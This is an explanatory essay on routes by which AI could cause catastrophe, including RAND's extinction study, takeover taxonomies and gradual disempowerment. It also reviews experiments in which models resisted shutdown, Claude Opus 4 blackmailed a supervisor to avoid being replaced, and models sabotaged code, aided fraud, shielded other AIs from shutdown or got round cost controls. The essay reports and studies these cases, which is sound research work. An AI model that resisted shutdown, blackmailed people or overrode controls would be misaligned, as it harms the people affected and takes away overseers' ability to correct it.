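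Critics can misuse the conjunction fallacy too. Yudkowsky's multiple-stage objection to Carlsmith's estimate also applies to stories, since someone who objects to each step separately may forget how much the earlier steps would change the later ones. A detailed story in which AI takes nobody's power away also has many steps, because someone has to align the systems, keep them aligned through many upgrades and prevent reckless competitors from doing worse. A fair comparison is between all the futures with a takeover and all the futures without one, and judging how likely each group is requires surveying many routes, as RAND's study of human extinction does.

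### Whether people would have many chances to intervene

A long sequence of events can also seem reassuring, because each step gives people an opportunity to stop. Steven Pinker argues simply that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, people shouldn't build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to provide its energy and chips, so it would want to preserve us much as we want to preserve the plants that produce our oxygen. To do without us, it would need a fully automated economy, and people could reconsider at many points before that existed. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice that computers were killing them and turn the computers off. He has since become more worried about AI, mainly because of malicious users.

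Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument from "checkpoints". A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several of them:

1. building it;
2. giving up control of the resources it needs;
3. automating the whole economy;
4. giving it access to weapons of mass destruction;
5. losing the ability to shut it down.

At every checkpoint people can intervene, so they are able to prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

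Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after the superintelligence exists. They argue that it could make money on financial markets and buy what it needed, or hack into weapons it had not been given. It could also leave copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off, and become so integrated into power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause a disaster.

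Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the decision whether to build a dangerous system, but they see two difficulties. People would have to recognise the danger in advance, although new models sometimes show unexpected abilities and tools for examining their inner workings can mislead. Everyone capable of building the system would also have to hold back. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading company agreed. Swoboda and colleagues infer that companies are unlikely to behave better when more money is at stake.

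Their sharp division between before and after leaves out the most interesting period in *AI 2027*. Agent-4 is better than people at AI research, but it runs on one company's computers and still needs human help. The researchers catch it misbehaving, and they could switch it off that day. Checkpoints in this period might be quite effective, provided people recognise the evidence and are willing to give up the benefits. The argument from checkpoints gets stronger the longer this period lasts, which is one reason the speed of AI progress matters so much.

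The protection provided by multiple checkpoints also depends on why people might fail to use them. If ten checkpoints each had an independent 30% chance of stopping a dangerous AI, it would get past all ten only about 3% of the time. But if fear of losing to China decided the outcome at every checkpoint, ten would be little better than one, and the AI would get through about 70% of the time. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps Agent-4 and the government builds the robot factories for much the same reason, fear of losing to China.

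The argument refutes the claim that catastrophe is inevitable. It establishes that people could prevent it, though they may still be very unlikely to. It also gives people a practical reason to prepare, because a checkpoint is useful only if someone has the authority and means to act when it comes.

Some people are now trying to create such checkpoints. By September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, prominent companies and individuals had called for coordinated ways to slow development, which is more than any leading company offered in 2023. US Representatives Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu had introduced a bill that would require developers of powerful models to have "kill switches", but it had made little progress. Such a switch could work on Agent-4 in September 2027 of the story, but not on Sable once a copy was running on computers that Galvanic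 didn't know about.

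## Systematic studies of pathways to catastrophe

The Agent-4 and Sable scenarios call for different defences, so anyone planning defences needs to know what other kinds of disaster are possible. A single scenario can't show this because it follows only one route. Researchers who map many routes divide the possible disasters by cause, speed or responsible actor, then work out what would have to be true for each to happen.

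In *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell use fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts from the failure to prevent, such as a reactor meltdown, and divides its possible causes with a series of questions. If every possible answer has a branch, the tree covers every case, and if no case belongs on two branches, the total risk is the sum of the branches' risks. Five routes with a 2% chance each therefore make a 10% risk, even if a reader would dismiss any one of them. Adding steps to a single story, by contrast, makes that story less likely.

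A tree can easily be complete without being useful. Critch and Russell point out that sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case, but we would learn nothing from it. Adding a branch labelled "other" also completes any tree, but people tend to underestimate that branch's probability. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. When the psychologists left out several major causes, people moved far too little of those causes' probability to "all other problems".

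### RAND's search for a route to extinction

RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

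Extinction is hard to cause because people are numerous and widely scattered. RAND's team thought a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. The team examined three threats that people often consider existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes their conclusions at length.

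| Route | RAND's finding | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | There are too few warheads to kill everyone directly or ruin all the world's farmland |
| Engineered pathogens | The team could not say whether extinction was likely, and could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless something reached them too |
| Climate manipulation | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | It would take industrial production on a huge scale, hidden from governments |

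The nuclear finding is about extinction, and a nuclear war that fell short of it could still kill billions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, RAND thought that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems have strict safeguards. That could change if governments gave AI a role in launch decisions, or if an AI gained unauthorised access.

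The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which the team called a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis. But humans could also make these gases without AI, so the finding doesn't establish how much AI would add to the danger.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

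1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The fourth requirement explains why the AI in *AI 2027* waits for its robots before killing anyone. People can also watch for it. In a separate paper, RAND researchers consider the possibility that millions of robots will one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. They think robots will do more good than harm in most settings, but that combining very capable AI with mobile, dexterous robots could make society as a whole vulnerable.

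The study is somewhat reassuring about the three routes, but less so about AI in general. A capable attacker might combine several methods, as the team acknowledges, and the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next. An AI also might not need to kill many people to take control. Denmark surrendered within hours of the German invasion in April 1940, after very few deaths, because further resistance looked hopeless. An AI that gained power in a similar way could take its time over whatever it did next. Even if it let everyone live, permanent disempowerment would still be an existential catastrophe.

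The team's most disputable conclusion is that human extinction is plausible only if someone deliberately seeks it. That may be true of nuclear weapons, pathogens and greenhouse gases. But people have unintentionally wiped out many species by clearing land for farms. An AI system or an automated industry could do the same to us, and RAND's three routes don't include that possibility.

Vermeer opposes halting AI development because he thinks people should not give up its benefits to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers but would do little to stop an AI that gained control by other means.

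### Sorting disasters by who is responsible

Critch and Russell's fault tree covers all harm that AI could do to a whole society, from mass unemployment to extinction. It sorts these harms by whether anyone in particular is accountable for creating the technology, what effects its creators expected and whether they meant to do harm.

| Type of risk | Who is behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | No single group | In 2010, trading programs from many firms interacted and briefly wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market |
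| Bigger than expected | Creators who expected little effect | An advice chatbot spreads to half of all young adults, and whole groups of friends quit their jobs |
| Worse than expected | Creators who expected to do good | An email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them anxious |
| Wilful indifference | Creators who accept the harm for profit | A company keeps a profitable system that makes its users cause problems for one another |
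| Criminal weaponisation | Criminals or terrorists | A group builds AI for an attack |
| State weaponisation | Governments | A state uses AI in war or against its own people |

Most research on extinction has concerned a single misaligned system. That leaves out much of the tree, since a system that did exactly what its creators wanted could still cause harm of the first, fourth, fifth or sixth type. But the tree's questions are about the creators, so it has no separate branch for an AI with its own hostile goals. Agent-4 would fall in the same branch as the email assistant or the indifferent company, depending on what OpenBrain expected, although defending against Agent-4 would require very different measures.

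*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only disasters that kill all or almost all humans, and sorts them by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, another institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. It illustrates each category with a short story, because people who hear warnings about extinction often ask how it would happen.

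In the story about states, governments program fleets of drones to attack automatically when an enemy crosses certain lines. Each counterattack crosses another line, and leaders who want to stop look weak to their own people. Nobody aims for extinction, but Critch and Tsimerman call the result intentional because the killing began with an intent to kill someone.

In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots gain legal rights, then jobs, then votes. Farmland becomes more profitable for solar panels than for crops, and people who can no longer compete for food starve. Humanoid robots become common from 2027 in the story, which looks too early, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the date. If the mechanism is possible, RAND's first requirement, an objective of causing extinction, is unnecessary.

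Two other surveys concentrate on AI takeover. "Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios" (2021), by Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin, compares published scenarios by how suddenly AI becomes powerful, whether one system or many take over, and what makes their goals go wrong. The comparison shows that speed and number are separate questions, since many systems could take over within months and one system could slowly pull ahead of the rest. An argument against a sudden leap by a single machine, like Collier's complaint about Sable, therefore doesn't apply to most of the scenarios.

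"Clarifying AI X-risk" (2022), by researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reviewed accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe and sorted them by technical cause. The main causes were the two that Carlsmith describes: flawed rewards, and wrong goals learned from good rewards. The researchers expected the two to occur together and lead to a misaligned system that seeks power. Sorting by technical cause helps a laboratory choose its experiments. Critch and Russell's classification is more useful to legislators because it deals with whom to regulate.

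### Losing control without a takeover

Critch and Russell's story "The Production Web" shows how responsibility could be spread so widely that nobody can stop a disaster. Companies buy software to assist their managers and find that it can do the managers' jobs. Firms that insist on keeping people fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, transport and manufacturing trade mostly with one another because they can make deals faster, and eventually they can supply one another with everything they need.

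For years this makes people better off, because goods are cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. But the companies' software has learned, by imitating business leaders, to pursue a mixture of profit, size and status. Once the companies no longer need human customers or workers, they have no commercial reason to preserve farmland, drinking water or breathable air. By then people depend on them too much to switch them off easily. Critch and Russell compare the companies to the fossil fuel industry, which humans built but now struggle even to regulate.

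This scenario requires the automation of every essential job, including those in power stations, repairs and chip factories, but it doesn't require any AI to escape, lie or plan a coup. If even one essential job could be done only by people, they would have bargaining power for as long as they were willing to use it together.

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, had already described two ways people could lose control of AI. In the first, AI makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. Reported crimes are easier to measure than actual crime, and a company's quarterly profits are easier to measure than the long-term value it provides. AI systems that pursued such measures would make institutions look healthier while they served their purposes less well. Each such change would be hard to prove, and fewer people would understand the systems well enough to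 correct it.

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence. Training could produce such patterns by accident, much as competition could in the selection argument. They would behave well while good behaviour was useful to them. Then a shock such as a war or a large cyberattack might make many systems fail at once, leaving people unable to recover control. Christiano called the first ending a whimper and the second a bang. In an interview with AXRP (2021), he said people could not simply reverse course after handing most of their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from trying.

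### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest account of how this might happen. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. Even the cruellest governments needed farmers, soldiers and officials, and eventually collapsed if they couldn't keep them alive. This second protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

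Wages account for about 60% of American output and consumer spending for about 70%. People earn money by working, and what they buy with it largely determines what companies produce. If AI replaced their labour, they would lose that income. Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures towards replacing workers with AI. AI systems work without rest and are easy to copy, while employing people involves payroll taxes and safety rules. Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. Students may also stop training for jobs that they expect AI to take, which makes it even harder to keep people in those jobs.

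Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them to workers. If AI raises output to 1,000 but cuts the workers' share to 2%, they receive 20 units, a third of what they had. Whether people are worse off overall depends on who gets the other 980. If they own shares in the AI companies, or governments redistribute the profits, everyone could be rich. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome relative disempowerment if people live comfortably but direct a shrinking share of the economy, and absolute disempowerment if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food.

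Culture has also depended on people to make it, enjoy it and pass it on. A movement usually has trouble keeping followers whose lives it ruins. If AI systems wrote most of the songs, news and arguments, and many people's closest companions were AI, ideas could spread widely without being good for the people who held them. Companies and governments could also use these systems to make people more comfortable with losing influence.

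States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives ordinary people power even between elections. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. An automated army would follow such an order unless someone had designed it to refuse. Similarly, a government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens, and it could use AI to monitor and influence them.

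The three systems could also undermine one another. People who lost their economic power might turn to the state for protection, but AI companies could use their wealth to influence the state first. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of such effects. Suppose that each percentage point of influence people lose costs them another k points through its effects elsewhere, and that those losses have further effects of the same relative size. An initial loss of 10 points grows to

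10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10/(1 − k).

People end up losing 20 points if k is 0.5, 50 if it is 0.8, and all 100 if it is 0.9. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that k is above zero, but they have not measured it, and the claim that humanity would permanently lose its influence requires a high value.

"Gradual Disempowerment" concludes that aligning each AI system with its owner would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, because a perfectly obedient system would help its owner compete. For example, if a firm had to replace its staff to survive, its AI would help replace them. The paper also says that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

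### Would people notice and stop it?

New technology has displaced workers for centuries and still made most people richer, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. AI might be able to do the new work too. Even if people still found jobs because AI systems were reserved for more valuable uses, as economists could argue, those jobs might not pay a living wage. If a machine could do a person's daily work for $1, an employer would have no reason to pay the person more than that, which wouldn't be enough to live on if food costs $3 a day.

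Another objection is that people would see what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that anyone who resists the pressure to automate will lose out to those who don't, and that the winners will use their wealth to shape politics and public opinion. This reply is persuasive about individual companies but less so about whole countries, since a law can bind all competitors at once. Governments banned child labour even though many employers profited from it. However, the workers who campaigned for those laws could strike, and politicians needed their votes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that automation will erode this kind of leverage, people should use it while they still have it.

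*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Disempowerment that seems gradual compared with the sudden leap in Sable's story could therefore still happen too fast for a parliament to respond.

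People might also use AI to protect themselves. If everyone had a trustworthy AI system, it could warn them that they were losing influence and negotiate on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues are right that alignment alone doesn't ensure this protection, because a company with a million times as much computing power would have a far more capable negotiator. But people with reliable advisers would be much better placed than the confused citizens in most of these stories. How much the advisers help depends mainly on whether ordinary people get systems nearly as good as those their governments and employers use.

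*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power. That progress could be interrupted, because advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on peace, stable governments and an enormous number of paying customers. Mass unemployment could lead to riots, a collapse in demand or a government seizing the datacentres, and any of these might halt AI progress. Gradual disempowerment therefore has to become irreversible without first causing a crisis that stops it.

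*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many AI systems rather than one. Testing each AI model before release would not reveal it if it happened. In this pathway, damage builds up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. The paper therefore proposes that much of the prevention take place after release, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

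### The argument over specifics in September 2026

Newspapers and broadcasters began asking how AI could cause a catastrophe in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest at the danger. Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* reports that Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon admitted that he needed to get better at explaining how it would happen. The Los Angeles Times quotes him as writing, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

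Critics took this as a serious weakness. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in a story carried by Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they come to resemble religious arguments. She also doubted that AI could seize nuclear weapons, because nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. She noted that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to get in on a USB drive. But the worm did get in. The physical barrier protects a facility only if an AI lacks the ability to persuade or trick someone into crossing it, and that ability is RAND's third requirement.

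Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, objected to the idea that an AI could wipe out humanity with an engineered virus. He said that turning a computer design into a working organism is hard because every step has to happen in the right order and under the right conditions. If it were easy, he argued, designing drugs would be easy too. He added that instructions for chemical weapons have been public for years, but laws and controls on supplies have kept such weapons rare.

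Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, so a much smarter system might trick a scientist into making and releasing a virus. Nate Soares suggested that an AI might use an automated laboratory instead. Both replies explain how an AI could access a laboratory, but neither answers Xing's point that skilled people with good equipment often fail. A superhuman AI would presumably fail less often, though nobody knows by how much.

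Soares's main reply was that the specific route hardly matters. He worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and build weapons more advanced than ours. Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He found them acceptable in a debate but not as a basis for legislation, which he thought needs a chain of physical evidence. Stuart Russell defended such appeals by comparing humans to chimpanzees, who would probably not think of all the right answers if asked how humans could wipe them out.

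Sebastian Benthall (2026) objects in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* that most of the feared disasters are not really about AI. Whether anyone could make a virus that kills everyone, for example, is a question for biologists. If it is possible, someone might eventually do it without AI, so Benthall argues that people who fear it should invest in public health. This is a good argument for involving more biologists, but it understates how much timing matters. A virus that arrives in 2030 instead of 2060 leaves 30 fewer years to prepare. Benthall also recognises that an AI seeking to dominate people would be a different kind of threat, and thinks social scientists should study it.

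### Whether an unnamed path weakens the case

Whether the argument needs a specific route to catastrophe depends on what it is meant to prove. One credible route is enough to show that catastrophe is possible, and without any route that claim rests on general reasoning. Showing that catastrophe is likely doesn't require a route if there is good evidence that an AI will be both far more capable than people and willing to disempower them. Failing to name the route would then be little reason to doubt the claim, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their comparison with chess.

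A careful search that finds no easy route should still lower our confidence somewhat. Suppose someone puts the risk of AI-caused extinction at 20%, or odds of one to four. Suppose also that if the danger were real, a study like RAND's would have a 60% chance of finding no easy route, and if it were not, a 90% chance. After such a study, the odds fall to

(1/4) × (0.6/0.9) = 1/6,

which is a risk of about 14%. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would use methods that no human could anticipate would expect the same finding whether or not the danger was real, and should not change their estimate at all. But this works in both directions. Unknown methods that no search could rule out are not evidence of danger either, and Russell's chimpanzees would be equally bad at listing the things that humans can't do.

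Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability is harder to meet. Ruling out individual routes to extinction can never refute the claim that some route exists, whereas one clear example would refute the claim that none does, which is presumably why RAND's team started from the hypothesis that no such scenario exists. Percentages are no easier to test. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of catastrophe that range from 10% to 99.99%, and a decade without catastrophe would be weak evidence against a forecast that put the chance of one at 10%.

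The individual steps towards catastrophe are much easier to test than the whole pathway. Researchers can find out whether trained systems resist shutdown, whether they can deceive the people who oversee them, and whether robots can repair a power station without human help. People who expect catastrophe should say which of these developments they expect first and what result would change their minds.

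The complaint about missing details mostly doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, because every step relies on ordinary economic and political pressures, not an unknown weapon. Its defenders still have to address how strong those pressures are and whether people could reverse the result. They can look for evidence in wages, tax revenue and the number of important decisions that people still make themselves.

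Not knowing which route AI would take to catastrophe matters most when people decide how to protect themselves. Biologists can prepare for a pandemic, and engineers can keep AI away from nuclear command systems, but nobody can defend a target they haven't identified. If Soares is right that the real route will be one nobody thought of, the most useful precautions would block many routes at once, such as limiting how capable AI systems become or keeping them dependent on people for electricity, chips and repairs.

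## What experiments and incidents show about the premises

Researchers can test whether AI systems resist shutdown, break rules to gain resources or copy themselves, though they can't run an experiment on human extinction. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found little evidence of this kind. The best-established problem was specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the goal its designers wrote down but not the one they intended. For example, a healthcare system that went into use in 2019 predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care and so had lower costs, which led the system to rate them as less ill than White patients even when they had more chronic diseases.

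The evidence that good rewards can produce wrong goals was weaker. Researchers had trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese. But they could see only what the agent did, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned a goal or just a habit.

Hadshar found strong theoretical arguments for power-seeking, including the power-seeking theorems, but no public case of a real AI system seeking power. Some language models had produced statements about wanting to avoid shutdown, but these may have repeated what people write about AI. She called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". Her six interviewees all worked on existential risk, so they were unlikely to understate the evidence. Since then, researchers have produced far more evidence about power-seeking than about how systems acquire their goals.

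### Models that keep working after a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, began publishing shutdown tests in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the most comprehensive one. Palisade gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and a command that fetched the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered further problems. Three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

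Asking the models to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time even when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

A team at Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because it was unclear which instruction took priority. In the team's version of the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown immediately in only 7% of runs, and its written reasoning often raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. Once the instructions explained that shutdown took priority and how to comply, the model complied every time. It also complied when told that it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model, and when the shutdown came after it had finished its problems. The new instructions also eliminated resistance in two OpenAI models, though the team didn't test Grok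 4.

These results are evidence against a survival instinct, but the first-principles argument does not depend on one. A model that dodges a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is protecting its task, much like Omohundro's chess robot. The argument predicts this behaviour, but confusion about instructions explains it about equally well. Confusion is a weaker explanation when a model keeps resisting after clear instructions, as Grok 4 occasionally did.

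One sentence in the instructions removed most of the resistance, which fits Omohundro's proviso about counteracting the drives. This is reassuring about problems developers have already thought of, but less so about the many other ways a model might protect its task, because somebody would have to foresee each one. Palisade Research reported in February 2026 that a language model controlling a robot also resisted shutdown. In simulated trials, resistance again fell but did not disappear when the model was told to allow shutdown.

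Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that they would resist when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe, since a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals a system might have. He points out that nobody would suffer if a model finished a maths quiz, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model in one study. He is right that this test provides almost no evidence about catastrophes. But a system could cause one without recognising it, or could have goals that a catastrophe wouldn't harm.

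### A much larger test

More recent results suggest that resistance to shutdown is now rare in most models. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted shutdown requests into records of realistic work, including real conversations between developers and a coding assistant. They ran 63,000 tests on seven recent models and let each model check whether a request came from its operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on a set of software repairs, 1.4% of those on the developers' conversations, and 3.6% of those on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands.

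Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller number of tests without the check. In some of these, they hid a fake shutdown request in a file that the model had to read, so that stopping was the mistake. The results for Terminal-Bench show why a model's willingness to stop isn't a complete measure of safety:

| Model | Failed to stop when it could check the request | Failed to stop when it couldn't check | Stopped for a fake request |
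|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When Claude Fable 5 had no way to check whether a request was genuine, it ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests and all but one of the fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all the genuine requests and most of the fakes, so anyone who could insert a sentence into its files could probably stop it. Fable 5 had a perfect score when it could check, which suggests that it had ignored genuine requests out of suspicion and not to avoid being shut down.

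Suspicion doesn't explain every failure. In the developers' conversations, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models replied that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi treated a warning that its budget was almost used up as a reason to hurry. On the software repairs, failures rose from 0.3% early in the work to 1.2% near the end, as you would expect if training had rewarded models for finishing what they started. But on Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failures fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, largely because fewer of its replies called the request suspicious.

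Many of the failures may not have been resistance. When the models couldn't check requests, 77% of the failures involved a model that neither stopped nor refused, and usually just kept working. A model that overlooks a request is less dangerous than one that considers and rejects it, because the first has no reason to hide or to fight a more forceful shutdown. These experiments also tested only whether a model would stop when asked, and the operator could still have ended the program without the model's agreement.

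*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that the differences between companies' models come from training choices rather than something inherent in language models. The change in Grok fits this view. Grok 4 resisted being stopped more than any other model in Palisade's test, while Grok 4.6, in a different test, almost always stopped when it could verify the request. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but it seems that developers can train much of this behaviour away. The first-principles argument requires that such training fail in systems powerful enough to resist effectively, and nobody can test those yet.

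### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, gave AI models access to the email of a fictional company. A model could learn from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, so the objection that nobody would suffer doesn't apply to this experiment. The study covered sixteen models, including ones from OpenAI and Google, according to *Existential Indifference* (2026). Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts the blackmail rate for Opus 4 at up to 96%.

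Instrumental convergence predicts blackmail if the shutdown would stop the model from achieving a goal. But most of the models still blackmailed the supervisor when the researchers gave them no specific goal and said that the replacement would have the same goals, so an unfinished task can't explain the blackmail in that case. The models may have valued their own survival, reasoned badly about what the company needed, or recognised the beginning of a familiar kind of story and continued it.

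Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, take the last possibility seriously in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers were thrilled when Washoe, a chimpanzee, saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. The tapes showed that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that he mostly strung signs together until he got what he wanted.

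Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has relied too much on striking anecdotes and has too often lacked control conditions. They also object that it lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming and describes models in terms of human desires. They point out that the blackmail scenario put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal, as acknowledged in the supplementary materials. A model that blackmails someone in such a story may be playing a role, like an actor playing a gangster, so its behavior may be weak evidence of how it would act in other settings.

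They make a similar point about shutdown tests, arguing that a model that has to choose between finishing a quiz and shutting down faces conflicting instructions. It would face the same kind of conflict if someone asked it to recommend one dessert but also told it that another was better, and nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between them.

This is a strong objection to treating the 96% figure as an estimate of how often AI systems would blackmail people in real life. It is less reassuring about the danger itself, because a model that mistakes a real company's emails for fiction could still send a real threat. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they think the danger deserves to be taken seriously.

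### What happened to the blackmail

Anthropic reports that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Training on very similar scenarios could produce that result without making a model more trustworthy in general. Anthropic found that such training greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve performance on a separate set of alignment tests. It then changed its methods and says its models have continued to improve on those tests too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and that blackmail was one of several problems it found.

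Outsiders have trouble judging this progress because the scenarios are public. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes replications of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario using models from several companies. The models refused to do harm, although some ran out of space before finishing their refusals. The paper concludes that a proper test would need harder and less well-known scenarios.

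*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. These failures are better evidence of misalignment than of power-seeking. For example, a model that coaches a whistleblower gains nothing for itself, and may be acting on moral views that its developers partly share.

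Models also sometimes protect each other. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes a study of seven models by researchers at two University of California campuses, in which the models sometimes disobeyed an order to prevent another AI from being shut down. Hendrycks predicted that AI systems would cooperate with each other rather than with people, but his reasons involved selection among relatives, and nothing suggests that selection produced this behaviour. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested instead that the models may have been imitating people, who often protect others, or may have had a general aversion to harming anyone. The fictional company in the study was called OpenBrain, as in *AI 2027*, so a model that recognised the name might have been continuing that story.

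*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid such ambiguities by looking for logical inconsistencies in models' decisions. A model would be inconsistent if, for example, it recommended replacing a competitor with a better system but objected to the same replacement when it was the system being replaced. This test doesn't need a scenario with a villain or a dramatic deadline. However, a model could give biased advice and still do nothing to prevent its replacement.

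### When the honest route is closed

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports an experiment that meets many of Summerfield and colleagues' objections. The researchers gave ten models seven routine tasks, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one task, a model has to save the results of a training run before a cost control ends the run. It can export the results and ask for more time, or it can disable the control. In another task, it can cover a budget shortfall by taking a different team's credits without approval. Each task had eight versions, which differed in details such as whether anyone was watching and how much was at stake. The researchers scored the models' actions rather than what the models wrote about them.

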